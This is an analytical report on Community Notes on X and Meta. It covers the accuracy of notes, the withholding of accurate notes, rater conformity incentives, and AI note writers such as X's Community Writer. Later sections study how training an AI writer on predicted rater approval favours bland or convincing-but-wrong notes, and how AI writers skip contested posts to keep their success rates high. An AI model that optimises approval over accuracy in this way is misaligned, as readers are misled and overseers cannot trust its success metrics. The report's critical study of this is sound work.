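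*The trust-consensus paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that monitors extremism and disinformation, graded notes without first selecting false posts. As part of their analysis of the 2024 US elections, the researchers reviewed the 25 proposed notes with the most votes. They judged 11 to be accurate, necessary and in line with X's standards, but X had published only two of these and withheld the other nine, or 82%.

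Eleven notes are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval would run from 48% to 98% even if they were a random sample, and the notes with the most votes are an unusual group. The other 14 did not meet the reviewers' standards, so X had good reason to withhold many of the notes with the most votes.

The institute also found that notes appeared faster on political posts than on others, after a median of 13.2 hours compared with 16.8. These figures cover only notes that X eventually showed, so they don't measure how long deadlocked notes remain unpublished. They do suggest that political notes with broad support appear quickly and that the main obstacle is getting that support. De la Fuente and colleagues warn that publishing more notes on divisive subjects could reduce trust in the programme, but they did not test this.

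### When a false post has no note

A false post may have no note because nobody wrote one. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue examined two samples of 50 widely seen posts. One had false or harmful claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton, and the other had false claims about the identity of the gunman who tried to kill Trump in July 2024. The table converts the institute's percentages into approximate numbers of posts.

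| Subject of the false claims | Note shown | Note proposed but not shown | No note proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes Helene and Milton | 5 | 22 | 23 |
| Gunman's identity | 11 | 6 | 33 |

About two-thirds of the posts about the gunman had no proposed note, so a lower threshold would not have helped. The hurricane posts more often had a proposed note that was withheld, but the institute does not report whether those notes were accurate. Many may also have been withheld because too few people rated them, not because raters disagreed.

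This ambiguity affects a widely reported figure from the 2026 midterms. NewsGuard, which rates the credibility of news sites, announced in October that X had failed to flag 93.1% of false claims about the elections. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that 13 posts carried notes but does not give the total number of posts examined. If those 13 were the remaining 6.9%, NewsGuard must have examined 188 or 189 posts.

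International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) makes clear that the 93% refers to posts, and reports that posts spreading 23 of the 27 false claims (85%) went unflagged. Neither percentage separates posts for which nobody wrote a note from posts where X withheld an accurate one. NewsGuard's figure therefore shows that Community Notes left most of these posts uncorrected, but not how much of that was due to the consensus threshold.

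Such results also depend heavily on which posts the auditor selects. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked at posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. On X, 20.5% of them had a note, about three times the share in NewsGuard's sample. AFP's fact-checks covered subjects such as vaccines and nicotine as well as elections, which may explain part of the difference.

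### Meta's notes in the 2026 midterms

On Instagram, only 3.0% of the posts that AFP had fact-checked carried a note. Meta responded that its programme was newer than X's and that it labelled twice as many posts a day as its former fact-checking programme in the United States. Both figures can be correct if Meta's contributors mostly write about claims that professional fact-checkers do not cover.

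The midterms were the first nationwide US vote since Meta ended that programme. *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians* (Mantzarlis, 2026) analysed 6,519 notes that Meta showed on Facebook, Instagram and Threads between 4 October and 3 November. Mantzarlis used an AI model to identify the notes about US politics. It found 1,669, about a quarter of the total, and he agreed with 90% of the classifications he checked by hand.

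Some of the notes corrected false posts by politicians, which Meta had not allowed its professional fact-checkers to flag. But many offered opinions or unnecessary context instead of correcting anything. People from different camps can agree that a note is helpful even when the post contains no error, so a note that passes the threshold isn't necessarily a fact-check.

Nobody outside Meta can calculate how many accurate notes its threshold blocked during the midterms, because Meta does not publish the notes it withholds. In March 2026 the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, said the company had promised to release data comparable to X's. The board understood this to include the notes' text, ratings and status history. According to De la Fuente and colleagues, Meta said in September 2025 that contributors had written more than 15,000 notes and that it had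 published 6% of them. That share is lower than X's, but without the withheld notes, outsiders cannot tell whether Meta was blocking more good notes or receiving more bad ones.

### How accurate are the notes?

The best evidence on the accuracy of notes comes from a study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines. A team led by researchers at the University of California San Diego took a random sample of 205 notes from the year after December 2022, when X launched the programme worldwide. The reviewers included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist. According to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*, the reviewers judged 97% of the notes accurate, 2% partly accurate and 0.5% inaccurate. They agreed on the accuracy of 96% of the notes before discussing their differences.

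X had probably shown all of these notes, though CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota, does not say whether it had. The researchers drew their sample from 45,783 notes, whereas the Center for Countering Digital Hate's 2024 download contained more than a million. The smaller number fits a year of published notes much better than a year of all proposed notes. De la Fuente and colleagues also describe the study as covering notes "applied to" vaccine misinformation.

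If X had shown the notes in the sample, the threshold let through very few errors about vaccines, but the result does not measure how accurate the withheld notes were. If the sample did include withheld notes, the threshold would look worse, because X would have been withholding notes that were almost all accurate. In either case, the result may not carry over to elections, where reviewers do not always have the equivalent of medical evidence to settle a claim.

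Audits that start from false posts also miss the harm that a threshold prevents by keeping false notes off accurate posts. Columbia Journalism Review describes a proposed note that wrongly dated an MSNBC clip of a large crowd in Boston to 2017. The clip showed a No Kings protest from October 2025. X never approved the note, but screenshots of the draft circulated, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on them in a post that he later deleted.

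None of these audits graded a random sample of X's undecided notes, which is the most direct way to estimate the suppression rate. That rate depends heavily on how many of the withheld notes are accurate. According to NoteTracker, X shows 10.9% of notes, or 109 in every 1,000. If 97% of those are accurate, as in the vaccine study, X shows about 106 accurate notes and withholds 891 notes of unknown quality. If 10% of the withheld notes were accurate, X would be withholding 46% of all accurate notes. At 25% the suppression rate would be 68%, and at 50% it would be 81%.

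The existing samples do not show which of these figures is closest. In the Los Angeles case, 85% of the notes were accurate, but DiResta had chosen a claim that was already known to be false. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue approved 44% of the notes it graded, but it had chosen the ones with the most votes.

A random sample would also need to account for duplicates, since withholding an accurate note is no loss if the post already displays another one. Reviewers should grade the notes without seeing their ratings, then report deadlocked notes separately from those with too few ratings. X's public data already contain what such a study would need, except the reviewers' judgments.

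## How the rule changes what raters do and which notes stay up

Contributors to Community Notes know that a note needs support from both sides. Since September 2022, their standing has also depended on how often their ratings match the final outcome. Both can change how they rate, so the threshold may affect the ratings as well as which notes pass.

### What contributors gain by matching the outcome

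In September 2022, Twitter announced that new contributors would start with a "Rating Impact" score of zero and could write notes only once they reached five. Under the rules quoted by Social Media Today, the score rises when a contributor rates a note before it has a status and the rating matches the status it later reaches. The score falls when the rating is the opposite. According to *Auditing the Auditors*, writers also lose the right to submit notes if at least three of their last five end up "Not Helpful".

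Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores* describes a separate score that determines whose ratings count in the algorithm's second round. This round excludes contributors whose ratings matched notes' final status less than 66% of the time. The score counts only ratings made in a note's first 48 hours and before it had a status, so nobody can raise it by copying known results. A contributor with 30 counted ratings would need at least 20 matches to qualify.

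These rules give people a reason to rate carefully, and they filter out some raters who vote against everything from the other side. BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive* (2022) quotes a 21 December post in which the company said, without giving figures, that the writing requirement had greatly increased average note quality.

Notes that stay undecided do not change anyone's Rating Impact. X had shown none of the 51 accurate notes about the Los Angeles vote count when DiResta examined them, so contributors who had rated them "Helpful" would have gained nothing. Rating notes on contested subjects is therefore a poor way to raise Rating Impact, even for someone who always rates honestly. At the display rates of June 2026, a contributor who marked 100 typical notes about scams "Helpful" could expect about 27 of those ratings to match the notes' final status, compared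 with about six for 100 notes on Israel and Gaza.

### A model of the incentive

In *Auditing the Auditors*, the researchers model a contributor who cares about both honesty and agreement. Let *r* be the rating that the contributor thinks the note deserves, *m* the outcome they expect and *a* the rating they give. They choose *a* to minimise

*ρ*/2 × (*a* − *r*)² + (1 − *ρ*)/2 × (*a* − *m*)²

where *ρ*, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight they put on honesty. The best choice is a weighted average of belief and expectation:

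*a* = *ρr* + (1 − *ρ*)*m*

Suppose a contributor thinks a note deserves 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 but expects an outcome of 0.1. If *ρ* is 0.8, the contributor rates the note 0.74. If *ρ* is 0.4, the rating drops to 0.42. On a form with only two buttons, a contributor whose rating is 0.42 would probably press "Not Helpful" for a note they believe is good.

The researchers prove that if everyone rates honestly, the algorithm's helpfulness scores approach the true ones as the numbers of contributors and notes grow. The true scores reflect what contributors honestly think of the notes, which may differ from whether the notes are accurate. If contributors shift their ratings toward the outcome they expect, at least one score settles on the wrong value, and more ratings do not fix it. The algorithm also places the most moderate members of the minority on the majority's side, so the minority looks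 smaller than it is.

The model assumes that the pressure to conform grows as notes become more controversial. X's rules give some reason to doubt this, because contested notes usually stay undecided and dissenting on an undecided note carries no penalty. The pressure should be strongest when a contributor is confident that a note will get a status and can guess which one.

### Signs of conformity after September 2022

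To look for such behaviour, the researchers reconstructed contributors' viewpoints week by week from June 2022 to May 2023 and split the period at 1 October. They defined the minority as the side of zero with fewer raters.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Raters on the minority side | 41.6% | 36.2% |
| Minority raters' average distance from zero | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Correlation between viewpoint match and rating, same 1,202 contributors | 0.792 | 0.525 |
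| Posts on contested topics whose first note became "Helpful" | 6.1% | 12.6% |
| Posts on other topics whose first note became "Helpful" | 6.2% | 19.9% |

The correlation measures how well the match between a rater's viewpoint and a note's viewpoint predicts the rating. It fell among people who were active both before and after the change, so the drop is not due only to newcomers replacing older contributors.

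The success rate for first notes rose on all topics, but less on contested ones. The overall rise was partly because X relaxed its definition of "Helpful" at about the same time. Contested topics' share of newly noted posts fell by 3.4 percentage points. Among 1,052 existing contributors, the minority shifted its ratings away from contested notes by 7.5 percentage points relative to everyone else, but did not rate fewer notes overall.

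The topic labels are not very reliable. Three automatic methods of sorting notes agreed on only 10.89% of the notes that all three could classify, and the researchers counted arguments over the footballers Messi and Ronaldo as contested but climate change as uncontested. The result also held when they instead defined contested notes as the fifth that most divided raters. The success rate fell from 14.3% to 8.0% for those notes and rose from 13.1% to 26.5% for the rest.

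A shift between topics can happen without dishonest ratings. Contributors had good reason to write notes on subjects where notes reach a status.

### Other explanations

Much else changed in the same months. Twitter began showing notes to all its US users on 6 October and was admitting contributors in larger groups. Elon Musk completed his purchase of the company later that month, and Poynter (2022) reported that notes rose from 41 a day just before the sale to 131 a day afterwards. The algorithm estimates everyone's viewpoint from all the ratings together, so an influx of new contributors and subjects can change an existing contributor's score even if that person's rating habits stay the same.

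The newcomers' politics do not explain the minority's decline. About half of the newcomers were on the minority side, compared with roughly 31% of existing contributors, so their arrival should have enlarged the minority.

A more serious problem for the conformity explanation is that existing contributors could write notes without earning any Rating Impact for all but the last 11 days of the period studied. The researchers measured the fall in correlation among these contributors, using ratings from August 2022 to 1 January 2023. According to the post that BGR quotes, only new contributors needed a score of five to write notes until 21 December 2022, when the company extended the rule to everyone.

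Existing contributors nevertheless shifted toward the majority between October and January, while new ones on average did not. More of the new contributors than of the existing ones were on the minority side, which suggests that the lack of a shift was not because they had conformed from their first rating. The writing requirement itself is unlikely to be the main reason existing contributors shifted. They may have cared about their scores or feared losing influence over results.

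The algorithm's predictions also got worse, as its average squared error on the ratings used to fit it rose from 0.049 to 0.106. If contributors were converging on a shared idea of the outcome, their ratings should have become easier to predict. But they may have had very different ideas of the outcome, and an influx of new people and subjects could also explain the larger errors.

The study also did not check whether the viewpoint minority's ratings were right. Its members may have been rejecting accurate notes out of loyalty, in which case moving toward the outcome would have improved their ratings.

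### Less bias or more conformity?

*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* interprets a similar change more favourably. It compares the last eight months of the old percentage rule with the first seven months of the bridging algorithm. Contributors' viewpoints became less sharply divided into two camps from March 2022 onward, and the result held for people who rated notes in both periods.

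That decline began six months before Rating Impact. The data in *Auditing the Auditors* start in June 2022, so part of the change that it links to Rating Impact may continue an earlier trend. The paper found a further, abrupt drop in division around 1 October, but estimated it from only nine weeks on each side, while the company was changing several things at once.

The study of the bridging algorithm also mapped which contributors approved or rejected one another's notes. It measured how neatly they split into two camps that approve of their own side and reject the other, compared with a random arrangement of the same approvals and rejections. This score fell from 0.740 to 0.649, meaning that approvals and rejections followed camp lines less consistently, while the share of relationships that were negative rose from 32% to 39%.

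The researchers suggest that contributors may have turned to "Not Helpful" ratings to earn Rating Impact, because spotting an obvious flaw takes less work than checking a note's sources. This can explain little of the increase, because Rating Impact started only in the last month of their study.

They also asked outsiders to judge 160 notes, half from each period, with ten people rating each note. The average score, the percentage who found a note helpful minus the percentage who did not, rose from 15.5 to 28.8, but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.155). Because the researchers drew the notes at random, whether or not X had shown them, the test measures how well people wrote notes, not whether the bridging algorithm chose better ones.

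Less bias and more conformity would both weaken the link between a rater's viewpoint and their ratings. Telling them apart requires knowing whether each note was accurate and what outcome contributors expected.

| Note | Expected outcome | Change if bias falls | Change if conformity rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Shown | More "Helpful" | More "Helpful" |
| Accurate | Rejected | More "Helpful" | More "Not Helpful" |
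| Inaccurate | Shown | More "Not Helpful" | More "Helpful" |
| Inaccurate | Rejected | More "Not Helpful" | More "Not Helpful" |

The two explanations make different predictions only for notes that are accurate but expected to come down, or inaccurate but expected to stay up. Reviewers could grade the accuracy of such notes without seeing the ratings, and researchers could estimate the expected outcome from what happened to similar notes.

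Contributors need a score of five before they can write notes, which allows another test. If they conform in order to earn that right, they should conform less once they have it, but if they have really become less biased, the change should last. X could run a cleaner experiment by hiding the scores from a random half of new contributors and making those scores have no effect. It could also stop rewarding agreement and give more weight to raters whose judgments are consistent, as *Auditing the Auditors* proposes.

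### Notes that appear and then disappear

X keeps recalculating a note's score after displaying it, so the note can later disappear. Chuai and colleagues followed 437,396 notes from December 2022 to July 2024. X displayed 43,782 of them (10.0%), and 13,202 of those (30.2%) later disappeared. Some posts had another note that stayed up, but 9,828 of the 35,265 posts that had ever displayed a note (28%) had none that did.

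Notes on posts about politics or health were more likely to disappear, and notes on posts about science or the economy were less likely to. These differences are modest: a note with a 30% chance of disappearing would have an estimated chance of about 34% if the post were about politics and about 23% if it were about science. By comparison, US election notes appeared less than half as often as notes in general, so political notes are at a much greater disadvantage before they appear than afterwards. Notes were also more likely to disappear from posts by verified users and by left-leaning authors.

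Displaying a note attracts more ratings. Chuai and colleagues compared the four hours before and after a note appeared and found that ratings immediately began arriving 17% faster for notes that stayed up and 90% faster for notes that later disappeared. Most of the new ratings were favourable, and the notes that later disappeared gained more net support than those that stayed up.

The researchers then compared each rater's past ratings with those of the note's writer. After a note appeared, raters similar to the writer became more supportive and dissimilar raters became more negative, especially for notes that later disappeared. Dissimilar raters supplied only 7.9% of the ratings in this eight-hour window, but extra support from one side counts for little under the bridging algorithm, so a few objections from the other side can outweigh it.

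When Chuai and colleagues reran the algorithm without the dissimilar raters, helpfulness scores rose most for the notes that had disappeared. They conclude that notes disappear less because of their quality than because of polarised or strategic rating.

The rerun supports only part of that conclusion. The calculation looks for agreement between raters who usually disagree, so removing those most likely to oppose a note will usually raise its score, whether or not their objections were sound. The researchers did not grade the notes for accuracy. Dissimilar raters did turn against notes citing high-quality sources, which suggests that some good notes scored lower as a result, but a note can misuse a reliable source.

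The threshold itself would remove some notes even if nobody reacted to seeing them. In the earlier example, an accurate contested correction had a 26% chance of passing with twenty raters and a 0.2% chance with two hundred. If such a note appeared after lucky early ratings, later ratings would almost certainly remove it. To separate this effect from a backlash, researchers could compare notes just above the cut-off with otherwise similar notes just below it, since only those above it were shown publicly.

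Organised campaigns may account for other losses. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that became "Helpful" about three hours after a contributor proposed it. Shadow of Ezra, the account whose post received the note, asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote the note down, and the note lost its status after about a day. The timing suggests that the campaign may have contributed, but only subscribers who had joined Community Notes could rate the note, and nobody has shown how many did.

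The harm also depends on when a note disappears. If the rate of reposting halves every six hours, a note that appears three hours after the post and stays up for 24 hours is visible for about two-thirds of the post's reposts, and only about 4% come after it disappears. A note that disappeared within an hour or two of appearing would lose most of its effect.

### The people who cast most of the ratings

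A small group of contributors has an outsized influence on these results. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) examined about 184 million ratings by 1.3 million people and found that 20% of raters submitted about 80% of the ratings. This concentration increased between 2021 and 2022 and has changed little since.

The most active raters also appear more partisan. Nudo and colleagues estimated each rater's leaning from how they rated notes on posts by accounts identified as Democratic or Republican. Rating a critical note "Helpful" counted as leaning away from the post author's party, and rating it "Not Helpful" counted as leaning towards it. The most active tenth of raters split most sharply into two camps and leaned Republican overall.

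This measure can make accurate raters seem partisan. Someone who mostly saw accurate notes on Republican posts, and correctly rated them "Helpful", would look strongly anti-Republican. Part of the sharper split may also be statistical, because estimates based on few ratings are noisier and make the camps harder to tell apart.

Nudo and colleagues then reran X's published code without the most active raters. Removing ten of them took 4,587 of the 152,565 displayed notes (3%) off display and changed the status of 7,768 notes that X had rejected. These figures probably overstate what would happen on X, because the researchers switched off the lock that normally fixes a note's status after two weeks. Removing any ratings can also push a borderline note below the cut-off, so a fairer comparison would delete the same number of ratings at random.

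The researchers suggest capping how much any one person can rate, or giving the most active raters less weight. Either change would make the results depend less on a few people, but the 4,587 notes would not have appeared without ratings from those ten raters. More than half of X's undecided notes already have fewer than ten ratings, and a cap would leave more notes undecided unless other contributors rated more.

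## AI systems that write notes to win cross-group agreement

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose notes alongside human contributors. People still rate every note, and the bridging algorithm decides which ones appear, so a crowd oversees the AI's output directly. AI developers can also design systems to meet the threshold, since a system that can predict which notes will win agreement can write only those.

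By May 2026, eight AI accounts were writing half of the notes that X showed, according to the news site Indicator. DiResta (2026) reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme. X sets the agreement threshold for showing notes, and its parent company runs the largest AI system built to meet it, Community Writer, through several accounts. Miller and colleagues, who work for the parent company, say that Community Writer uses the same public interface and follows the same rules as outside developers' systems.

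### How the largest AI writer works

Community Writer starts with posts that users have questioned, either by requesting a note or by asking Grok whether they are true. X sorts these posts into four feeds. The smallest holds the posts with the most requests, and the largest includes posts that few people have questioned.

A model then estimates how likely each post is to end up with a shown note, based on the post's content and engagement and on how earlier notes on the same author's posts fared. Posts with low estimates go no further, except in the smallest feed, where the company has switched this model off.

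For the remaining posts, two versions of Grok search the web and X, and each writes up to three drafts. One version, CN Grok, has extra training on Community Notes data. Either version can decline to write if the post needs no correction or good sources are lacking.

The best draft from each version goes through filters called rejectors. One predicts whether raters will find the note helpful enough for X to show it. Another compares the draft with 100 recent notes that succeeded and 100 that failed. A third checks screenshots of the sources against any image or video in the post.

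After Community Writer submits a note, a deletion model checks the incoming ratings every 60 seconds. It can withdraw the note after three ratings if it predicts with very high confidence that the note will fail, and the required confidence is lower once there are five. Community Writer can therefore withdraw a note before X's own algorithm has scored it.

The table follows the posts in the largest feed from 2 to 29 June 2026.

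| Stage | Posts | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| In the feed | 682,889 | |
| Passed the post model | 116,649 | 17% |
| Draft written | 76,787 | 66% |
| Note submitted to raters | 8,981 | 12% |
| Note shown | 946 | 11% |

Raters saw notes on about 9,000 of these posts, while drafts for another 68,000 never reached them.

This selection saves raters a lot of work. Across all feeds, Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of shown notes while using 22% of ratings. It produced almost four times as many shown notes per rating as all other writers combined.

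### The quota

X limits how many notes an AI writer can submit each day. A new writer must first pass automated checks on 50 test notes, which cover working links, abusive language and whether the notes address the post's claims without adding opinion. After that, the limit depends mainly on the writer's hit rate:

hit rate = (shown notes − rejected notes) / all counted notes

A hit rate of 5% allows 15 notes a day, 10% allows 50, 15% allows 200, and 20% or more allows 500. The limit rises linearly between these points. X calculates the rate over the last 14 days and over the last 100 notes, and uses the higher figure.

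The 14-day calculation leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so that writers are not penalized when few people see a post. Deadlocked notes do count, so even an accurate one lowers a successful writer's hit rate.

Few human writers would do well under this system. Among human notes that have at least ten ratings or a final status, X shows 10.4% and rejects 9.0%. An AI writer with the same record would have a hit rate of 1.4%, the difference between the two, and could submit only five notes a day.

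Suppose an AI writer's uncontested notes appear 25% of the time and its accurate notes on contested subjects appear 5% of the time. Suppose also that X rejects none of its notes, all of them get enough ratings to count, and the writer always uses its full quota.

| Contested share of submissions | Hit rate | Daily limit | Uncontested notes shown per day | Contested notes shown per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
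| None | 25% | 500 | 125 | 0 |
| One quarter | 20% | 500 | 94 | 6 |
| Half | 15% | 200 | 25 | 5 |
| Three quarters | 10% | 50 | 3 | 2 |
| All | 5% | 15 | 0 | under 1 |

This writer can devote up to a quarter of its submissions to contested subjects without lowering its limit, although about 25 fewer of its notes in total are shown each day. Above a quarter, the limit falls quickly. Even a developer who cared only about contested corrections would do best by making them about a third of submissions, because a larger share lowers the limit faster than it adds contested notes.

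A writer that submitted only contested notes would also lose access to the largest feed. X reserves that feed for writers whose shown notes outnumber their rejected ones by at least 100 over 90 days, and this writer's margin would be about 68. The typical post is three hours old when it enters the largest feed, compared with nine or ten hours in the others. At the six-hour half-life used earlier, about 30% of a post's reposts happen in the first three hours and about two-thirds in the first nine or ten.

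### Contested corrections that raters never see

These rules probably remove some accurate but contested corrections before anyone rates them. This is an inference from the design, since Miller and colleagues do not report how many of the dropped drafts were accurate.

The post model learns from past posts, which its developers labelled by whether a note eventually appeared. If raters deadlocked over a post's accurate notes, that post has the same label as one that never needed a note. Authors' records could reinforce this, because X rarely shows the notes that contributors write on Elon Musk's posts, and a model trained on such records could learn to skip his posts. The deletion model receives separate rating counts for raters on each side and in the middle, so it can detect a note that divides the two sides.

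However, the rejector that predicts helpfulness is more lenient when more users have asked for a note, and the post model does not screen the most requested posts. A contested post can therefore still get a draft if many people request a note, though the rejectors may reject the draft.

Young's *World's First AI Community Note* describes an independent AI note writer that at first produced too many mediocre or bad notes. Young then added stronger filters and a check that the cited page supports the note.

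*AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026) has the best available data by topic, covering 31,464 AI notes and 392,451 human notes from September 2025 to March 2026. Purnell wrote the study for the R Street Institute, a think tank that opposes European-style rules on content moderation.

| Subject | AI notes shown | Human notes shown |
|---|---|---|
| All notes | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Satire and jokes | 25.9% | 6.6% |
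| Celebrities and entertainment | 22.2% | 11.2% |
| Politics | 15.8% | 5.7% |
| War and conflict | 13.2% | 7.1% |

AI notes on politics appeared almost three times as often as human ones. AI writers may be better at wording political corrections so that both camps accept them, which would be a real gain. They may also choose political posts on which the camps already agree. Success rates cannot distinguish between these explanations because they exclude the posts AI writers skipped and the drafts they dropped. Miller and colleagues break down their results by topic, but only for notes that X showed.

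The largest feed included 73.4% of the posts on which a human-written note had succeeded. The post model reduced this to 55.8%, so it discarded about a quarter of the posts in the feed where agreement had proved possible. There is no equivalent figure for posts whose accurate notes deadlocked.

Dropped drafts never enter X's public data, so an audit of withheld notes would miss them. If AI writers stopped submitting accurate notes that they predicted would deadlock, the measured suppression rate would fall even though readers would see no more corrections. X could check for this by having reviewers also grade a random sample of dropped drafts.

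### What the success rates leave out

The overall comparison, 18.0% against 8.9%, somewhat overstates the AI writers' advantage. They can submit only notes that call a post misleading, while about 18% of human notes say the post is not misleading, so those notes can never appear beneath it. Without them, the human rate would be about 10.9%.

Purnell also calculates a "verdict success rate", which is the number of shown notes divided by the number of shown and rejected notes. It is 88.8% for AI notes and 68.5% for human ones. Purnell treats this as a measure of quality that does not penalise writers when nobody rates their notes, but the rate also leaves out every deadlocked note. A writer with ten shown notes, one rejected note and 989 deadlocked ones would have a rate of 91%.

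This omission is large. Of the 22,499 undecided AI notes in the study, Purnell classifies only 7,040 as short of ratings. The other 15,459, almost half of all the AI notes, were caught by what he calls a polarisation filter. Not all of these were deadlocked, since Purnell says the filter can also catch a note that only one side has rated.

Purnell projects that X would show 6,193 more notes if the 7,040 notes short of ratings received enough of them. This assumes that these notes would succeed as often as notes X had already shown or rejected, and that the filter would catch none of them. If they instead succeeded at the same rate as the AI notes that had enough ratings, including those the filter caught, only about 26% would be shown, adding about 1,800 notes.

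Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, made a fairer comparison by looking at AI and human notes on the same posts. Between November 2025 and January 2026, their own AI writer submitted 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, which also received 1,332 human notes. X showed 13.07% of the AI notes and 18.02% of the human notes, the reverse of Purnell's result.

Timing may explain much of that gap. X released posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, so the AI notes usually came later and had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes. The algorithm penalizes large scores, which keeps the scores of notes with few ratings low.

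Li and Bakker also compared individual ratings, on a scale from 0 for "Not Helpful" to 1 for "Helpful". In their model, the AI notes' advantage was 0.098 among politically neutral raters and 0.095 among those on the left, but only 0.012 among those on the right. The AI notes had higher average ratings in all three groups, but a rule that requires agreement between left and right gives limited credit for a gain that comes mostly from left-leaning and neutral raters.

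In another test, the researchers recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. With so few ratings per note, only 2.40% of the AI notes and 1.89% of the human notes passed the threshold, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study gives good evidence that people like AI notes slightly more, but much weaker evidence that AI notes pass the threshold more often on the same posts.

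### Training a model on the crowd's ratings

Li and colleagues propose a way for an AI writer to learn from the ratings themselves, called reinforcement learning from community feedback. Ordinary RLHF often relies on a small group of paid labellers who choose between two answers. In the proposed method, a reward model would instead predict how different kinds of Community Notes raters would rate a draft. The system would combine these predictions to estimate the helpfulness score X's algorithm would give the draft, and training would push the language model toward drafts with higher estimated scores.

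Suppose a draft says plainly that a post is false, and the reward model predicts approval from everyone in one camp and 40% of the other. In the earlier scoring example, such a note scored 0.28, well below the cut-off of about 0.40. A softer draft that adds background but never says the post is false might get 85% approval in each camp and score about 0.43. Training would favour the softer draft. A polished but wrong explanation that 90% of each camp believed would score 0.48 and receive the highest reward of the three.

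Li and colleagues recognise both dangers. They warn that a model trained only to maximise this score would settle on a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style, and they suggest also rewarding drafts with new styles, framings or lines of research. That might make the notes more varied, but an original note can still omit a fact that one camp dislikes.

They also warn that models will get better at assembling convincing evidence for almost any claim, making errors harder for raters to spot. To help raters, they suggest having one AI system attack a note while another defends it. This could expose a fabricated source, but it would help less when raters reject a note because they dislike its conclusion.

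CN Grok puts a similar idea into practice. Miller and colleagues say its training uses information about what people previously found helpful, but they do not say whether the reward is a predicted helpfulness score.

The two evaluations of AI notes show how a note can win more agreement without being more accurate. In Li and Bakker's study, people who rated a note unfavourably tagged 15.4% of AI notes and 22.3% of human notes as argumentative or biased, averaged across posts. They tagged AI and human notes as incorrect about equally often (24.0% and 22.6%). Purnell found the same pattern.

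The AI notes in Li and Bakker's study cited more credible sources on average, which should help with accuracy, but neither study graded the notes' accuracy. Li and Bakker's AI writer was also prompted rather than trained on ratings, so their results do not show what training on ratings would do.

The threshold does stop some AI errors. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the misdated No Kings note came from an AI account called Zesty Walnut Grackle, and X never approved it.

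### Letting people correct the draft

A rating gives little information about what is wrong with a note. In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, which Grok drafts and then revises after contributors rate them and suggest changes. By suggesting a change, one person with good evidence can alter the text of a note, which a single rating cannot do.

*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined all 19,146 versions of these notes up to 5 May. Grok adopted 37.7% of suggestions that criticised a source but only 1.2% of those that expressed a value judgment. Those priorities are roughly right for a factual correction, though the researchers used another AI model to decide which suggestions Grok had adopted.

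Suggestions that challenged the draft's main claim were associated with a 0.085 increase in the helpfulness score, a sizeable step toward a cut-off of 0.40. Suggestions from strongly partisan contributors were associated with smaller gains. These estimates come from only 285 revisions and measure changes in how much people liked a note, not in its accuracy.

X showed 1.8% of collaborative notes, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human notes. The main obstacle seems to be a shortage of raters. Collaborative notes had a median of 5 raters, compared with 12 for other AI notes and 23 for human notes. Each revision also counts as a new note, and only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second. Disagreement may also contribute, since people who rate collaborative notes are more politically divided than other raters.

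De and colleagues suggest carrying ratings over from one version of a note to the next, using people who rated both to estimate how everyone else would react to the change. This would help notes short of ratings, but it would help a deadlocked note only if the revision changed some opponents' minds.

### A note writer for the midterms

DiResta, who had written about the failed notes on the Los Angeles vote count, built her own AI note writer before the 2026 midterms. It looks for note requests about US elections. Several models choose posts, draft notes and check one another's work, and DiResta approves each note before it goes to raters.

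Her first difficulty was finding evidence. Many state and local government websites block automated visitors, and election officials often answer rumours on Facebook or X, where her system cannot easily read the reply. It then has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker publishes the same information elsewhere. Some corrections are therefore late or missing for reasons unrelated to the threshold.

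The other difficulty was winning agreement across groups. DiResta found that an accurate, neutrally worded note may still not appear. AI systems' notes on the Los Angeles vote count had done no better than people's.

The quota would not be the main constraint on a small specialist system like hers. An AI writer with a hit rate of 7.4%, the share of election notes that X showed in June 2026, could submit 31 notes a day. The quota matters more for large-scale systems because they would lose the most by taking on contested subjects.

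### Scarce attention and wider coverage

Miller and colleagues argue that the selection is justified because raters are volunteers with limited time. Many undecided notes have too few ratings, and raters who work on notes with no chance of being displayed have less time for notes that might be. They add that contributors find it satisfying when a note they rated is displayed, which may encourage them to keep rating.

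AI writers have also increased the number of corrections. X showed 86% more notes per day in September 2026 than in September 2025. Of the posts with a shown note in June, 42% had proposed notes only from AI systems and 30% had them only from humans.

People can still write about any post that AI systems skip. Li and colleagues worried that human writers might lose interest once AI systems dominated, but this had not happened by early 2026. Purnell counted about 60,000 human notes in September 2025 and about 69,000 in February 2026. AI writers have since become far more active, so later figures would test this worry better.

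The argument from scarce attention is strongest if all shown notes are equally valuable. Suppose every note in the quota example gets 50 ratings. It then takes 200 ratings to get one uncontested note shown and 1,000 to get one contested note shown. Rating contested notes would be worthwhile only if a contested correction did at least five times as much good as an uncontested one.

The posts about the Los Angeles vote count spread a false accusation of election fraud to a very large audience. Community Writer's designers tuned it to maximise the number of shown notes, so correcting one of these posts counts no more than correcting a mislabelled holiday photo.

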